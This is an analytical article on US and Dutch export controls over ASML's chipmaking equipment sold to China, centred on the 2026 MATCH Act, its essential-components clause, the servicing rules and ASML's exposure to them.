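In January 2025 the Dutch government (2025) announced that it would extend its export controls to certain measuring and inspection equipment from April 1. The US had added controls on similar equipment in December 2024, so the Dutch change brought the two countries' lists closer together, although the Dutch government said the change covered only a very limited number of technologies.

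### Servicing the machines already in China

Export controls on new machines do little about those already in Chinese factories. The installed machines need regular maintenance and can quickly lose the precision that chipmaking requires if they don't get it. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment they had sold before the Dutch controls took full effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

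Euronews reported that the Dutch government's September 2024 policy required ASML to get a license for spare parts and software. This let the government limit maintenance but did not commit it to refusing any particular application.

The two governments also reached a "handshake agreement" to limit maintenance in China, but the Dutch drew back after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, according to two unnamed senior Biden officials quoted in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025). No text of the agreement is public, and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so it is hard to tell how firm the commitment was. By February 2025, Trump officials had raised the same request with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

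### The rules in December 2026

The zero threshold of 2023, the two FDPRs and the exemption for listed countries have no expiry date, so they should still apply in December 2026 unless BIS has amended them. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would end the allies' exemption if they did not adopt matching controls, which implies that the exemption was still in force then. The limits on US persons and the exemption for individual Americans who work for allied companies also have no expiry date.

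The December 2024 package includes a temporary license that allows American and allied equipment companies to keep having certain less sensitive parts made in China. The license expires on December 31, 2026.

The Dutch controls on DUV machines come from a separate national regulation, which the government amended again in November 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025). As long as that regulation covers the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the US zero threshold does not affect shipments of those machines from the Netherlands.

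## The MATCH Act and the Dutch response (2026)

Since September 2024, the Dutch government has decided which of ASML's DUV machines can go from the Netherlands to China, and the US government has largely exempted those shipments from its own license requirements. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would end the exemption unless the Dutch adopted controls as strict as the American ones. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the act.

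### What the House bill would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten cosponsors introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 2. As a first step, the Commerce and State departments would immediately start asking allied governments to adopt controls, and would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories that need them.

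After 150 days, the departments would have to certify to Congress that every allied country making such equipment had done so, or name the ones that had not. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. After that, they would have to impose American controls on exports from any country that still had not complied. This requirement is the main difference from the December 2024 rules, under which BIS claimed authority over Dutch machines but chose not to use it.

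Some of the controls depend on the type of machine. Every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay, would need a license for any destination in China, and officials would review applications under a "policy of denial." The US had previously restricted ASML's older immersion models mainly when they were going to advanced factories. Under the bill, a Chinese company that makes ordinary chips for cars couldn't buy one either. The bill would exempt factories that already exist when it becomes law and belong to companies based outside China and the other "countries of concern."

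Other controls depend on the customer. They cover any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and any facility of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, or the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. They also cover Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, and a long list of subsidiaries and partners. These customers couldn't receive any "applicable item," which means anything that US export rules cover or could cover. The definition includes foreign products with any controlled US content, and products with a chip presumably made using American technology. An older DUV machine that doesn't use immersion could therefore still be off limits to SMIC.

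### The "essential components" clause

Under the bill, Washington could control a machine that ASML ships from Veldhoven by claiming jurisdiction over the machine itself, as it did in 2023 and 2024. It could instead restrict "the end-uses of essential components" that are already under US jurisdiction, or do both.

An end-use restriction limits what a buyer can do with a product. For example, BIS could let ASML send a laser from San Diego to Veldhoven on the condition that ASML not install it in a machine for China. If ASML broke the condition, it would violate the terms on which it received an American product, whether or not the finished machine was under US jurisdiction.

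A laser shipped from San Diego is a US export, as are optics and top modules shipped from Wilton. BIS can require a license for any of them, whatever share of the finished machine's value they make up, because the content percentages matter only once the parts are inside a foreign machine.

Suppose a $50 million DUV machine contains a San Diego laser and Wilton optics worth a combined $6 million (these figures are invented). The American share is 12 percent, so the machine would fall below a 25 percent threshold. But if BIS blocked those parts, the machine couldn't print anything.

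Withholding a part is also easier to enforce than controlling the whole machine. Washington only has to stop the laser from leaving California, whereas controlling the machine means making a Dutch company follow American law in the Netherlands, possibly against the wishes of the Dutch government. BIS probably already has the power to block the laser. The bill would direct BIS to act if diplomacy failed, although BIS could choose to control the machines directly instead.

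The House bill doesn't define "essential." For DUV machines, the laser is the obvious candidate, followed by the Wilton optics that help the machine align layers and measure the wafer. Wilton's largest product, the EUV top module, matters much less because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. San Diego, where the lasers are made, may therefore give Washington more control over ASML's existing trade with China than Wilton does.

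An end-use condition would have a practical weakness, because Wilton's optics go into machines for customers around the world and BIS would depend on ASML's records to know which part went into which machine. ASML would have a strong reason to keep those records accurate, since it has thousands of employees and two major factories subject to American law.

### What withholding parts would do to new machines and repairs

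If ASML lost access to American lasers for its Chinese orders, it would need another supplier to finish those machines. Stockpiling lasers in Veldhoven wouldn't help, because an American laser remains under the EAR after it leaves the United States, so BIS could apply the condition to parts ASML already had in stock.

Machines already in China would keep working for a while, but parts of their DUV lasers wear out, including the chamber that holds the gas. A factory without replacements would eventually have to shut machines down or take parts from one to repair another. BIS can control US-origin spares even if ASML ships them from a warehouse in the Netherlands.

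Besides spare parts, the bill's definition of servicing covers calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote. A Dutch engineer would need a US license to talk a technician at SMIC through a fault by video call, and under the original bill the US would refuse it.

It is less clear how Washington would enforce this against a Dutch engineer using Dutch parts. A later version of the bill suggests "clarifying" General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to service or otherwise deal in an item when they know of an EAR violation connected to it. That could work for a smuggled machine, but it is harder to see how it would cover one that ASML sold legally years ago, unless the US first created a rule for the repair itself.

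### How Congress changed the terms

Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on April 13 with Senators Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer. It has the same 150-day deadline and a similar clause on essential components, but it puts more weight on diplomacy, describing a negotiated agreement as the "best and most sustainable path" and encouraging positive incentives.

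Before imposing controls on an ally's exports, US officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a conflict with the Dutch government could perhaps do so by declining to certify this. However, the Senate's definition of an applicable item is broader than the House's because it covers foreign products with any US content, even if that content is not controlled.

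Later in April, Baumgartner proposed a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. It replaced the policy of denial for exports with a "presumption of denial," which an applicant can in principle overcome. Servicing would still need a license, but officials would no longer have to refuse one.

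Although the revision was softer in some respects, it kept the clause on essential components and told officials to consider "deep ultraviolet light sources," optics and lasers when deciding which equipment and components to control. ASML makes all of these in San Diego or Wilton. The list would also help the US keep such components from Chinese companies trying to build their own lithography machines.

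The revised text also mentions removing allies' license exemptions from the EAR as one way to impose the controls. For ASML, that could mean taking the Netherlands off the list of exempt countries, which would apply the dormant 2024 rules to its machines. This would require much less legal work than writing a new claim to jurisdiction.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It also adopted a further amendment from Baumgartner, so the approved bill may differ in places from his revised text.

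### The defense bill

In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026, South China Morning Post). One of the other measures would restrict AI chip sales to China, and the other would require exporters to track where their AI chips go.

Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing than one that needs its own vote. But in September 2026 the bill was stalled until after the November elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

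Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of all three measures on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which drew partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Negotiators had settled on 150 days for allies, as in the original bills, and on requiring a US license for servicing instead of banning it. The table compares these reported terms with the earlier versions.

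| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | Revised House text, April 22 | Terms reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| License applications for equipment | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
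| Servicing at restricted factories | License, with a policy of denial | License, with a policy of denial | License, no policy of denial | License, no outright ban |

The change to servicing would let the Commerce Department decide how strict the policy is in practice. One administration could approve most repairs to avoid a dispute, and a later one could refuse them without going back to Congress.

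Despite Scott's approval, the measure was not yet law on December 7. That day, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the defense bill and had described Ricketts's legislation as "baked into" it. Scott said the same day that the three measures "could" accompany the next legislation Congress passed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

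Lawmakers have before removed export controls from the defense bill at a late stage. In 2025, Congress left out a proposal to limit Nvidia's chip sales after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied against it.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors argue that China cannot build an advanced chip industry without foreign machines, and that differences between US and allied rules let China keep buying them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Baumgartner said America and its allies should "move in lockstep." The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that without these machines China "can't make their own chips" and probably wouldn't be able to for years.

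Mast's claim is too strong if applied to all chips, because Chinese companies already make chips, reportedly including a 7-nanometer one in a 2023 Huawei phone. It is more convincing about expanding production, since Chinese factories need more immersion machines to make advanced chips in large numbers and foreign help to keep their existing machines working. A ban on new machines would therefore limit that production less if the US routinely approved repairs.

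Some supporters also saw a need to act soon. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China Committee, was one of the bill's original cosponsors. In April, he warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a letter that ASML planned to start shipping some of its DUV machines to China as early as the fall, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

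American equipment makers have a commercial interest in matching export rules abroad, because they lose sales when foreign competitors can supply customers they cannot. The revised House text reflects this concern and would forbid officials from using the extension in ways that harm US companies' technological lead over allied companies.

Other American businesses opposed the measure. Roll Call reported that groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia and Google, wrote to congressional leaders on September 3, arguing that it would damage diplomacy.

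### Objections from The Hague, Brussels and Beijing

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. It called the proposal an unacceptable use of "long-arm jurisdiction," according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reporting. The government was still resisting in late November (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026).

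The Dutch had already controlled all the immersion models that worried Washington in 2023, so the dispute is more about who reviews each sale than whether the machines are sensitive. The Dutch government decides case by case and can approve a machine for a factory that makes ordinary chips. To satisfy the original MATCH Act, it would have to refuse nearly all such applications, so it would still issue the decisions, but Washington would have determined most of them in advance. If the Dutch later relaxed their policy, the US would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that they had.

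The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly objected that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them, 葉 reported. A senior European official said that when the EU raised the matter, the White House replied only that Congress was acting on its own initiative. The reply suggests that the Trump administration had not fully adopted the bill as its own policy, though it may also have been a convenient way to avoid negotiating over the bill.

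China's government said earlier in 2026 that these and similar measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order," according to Roll Call. It also warned of disruption to semiconductor supply chains. Beijing could make compliance costly for ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described the company as at risk of being squeezed between the two countries.

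A ban could also encourage Chinese factories to buy from Chinese toolmakers, whose unproven immersion machines are now less attractive than ASML's. Every sale would help a Chinese toolmaker pay for its next design. The bill is meant to counter this by cutting those toolmakers off from American and allied components. Because controls lose their value once China has good alternatives, the bill covers equipment outside a fixed list, which includes immersion DUV, only if China cannot produce something comparable in high volume.

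### How much revenue is at stake

ASML told investors that China would provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal. IO+ estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

JPMorgan's figure is half of China's share of 2026 revenue, so the bank may have expected ASML to keep part of its Chinese business. That would be consistent with the bill, which exempts existing foreign-owned factories and allows some sales of older machines. ASML might also sell some of the canceled machines to customers elsewhere. The final effect depends heavily on servicing, since Chinese factories that can't buy new machines still have to pay to maintain their old ones.

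### Could ASML replace its American parts?

ASML could try to escape the clause on essential components by using no American parts in machines for China. The lasers made in San Diego would be the hardest parts to replace in bulk, but the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes excimer lasers for DUV lithography. Gigaphoton would need enough capacity to fill the gap, and ASML would have to make sure each laser worked with its machines. Zeiss has much of the expertise needed to make the optics, but ASML's own descriptions conflict on whether any ASML site outside Wilton can make them.

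ASML could also move the American work to Europe. But sending Veldhoven the instructions from Wilton for making a controlled part can require a US license, and BIS could slow the move by refusing one. ASML could then redesign the part in Europe without the American technology, but without much of the help of the engineers who know it best.

ASML does not appear to have published an estimate of how long this would take. Such work can be slow, as it was for ASML's EUV light source. Cymer shipped the first fully integrated source in 2009, but it was still not good enough three years later, when ASML agreed to buy the company to speed up the work. That was a new technology, so copying a mature laser or sensor should be quicker. ASML would still have to design the replacement, build it in quantity and prove that it could run in a factory for years. It is unlikely to do all this in the 150 days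 the bill gives allies.

Removing the American parts would end Washington's power to withhold them from ASML, but the chips in the finished machine would still be enough to bring it under US jurisdiction.

### What the United States would lose

A condition that applied only to machines for China would affect Wilton relatively little, since its top modules don't go there. San Diego would lose more, because for every DUV machine that ASML can't sell to China, Cymer loses the sale of a laser and years of spare parts.

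A general cutoff would be far more damaging, and the MATCH Act doesn't call for one. If Washington stopped Wilton's top modules from reaching Veldhoven, ASML couldn't finish EUV machines for anyone, including Intel and the factories that TSMC and Samsung are building in the United States. The Dutch government controls exports from the Netherlands, so it could respond by holding up machines and spare parts for American factories.

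Withholding the top modules made in Wilton would also hurt Connecticut. The site employed more than 3,000 people in 2023, and the modules have no other buyer. A threat to withhold them is therefore much less credible than a threat to withhold a DUV laser from a machine bound for China.
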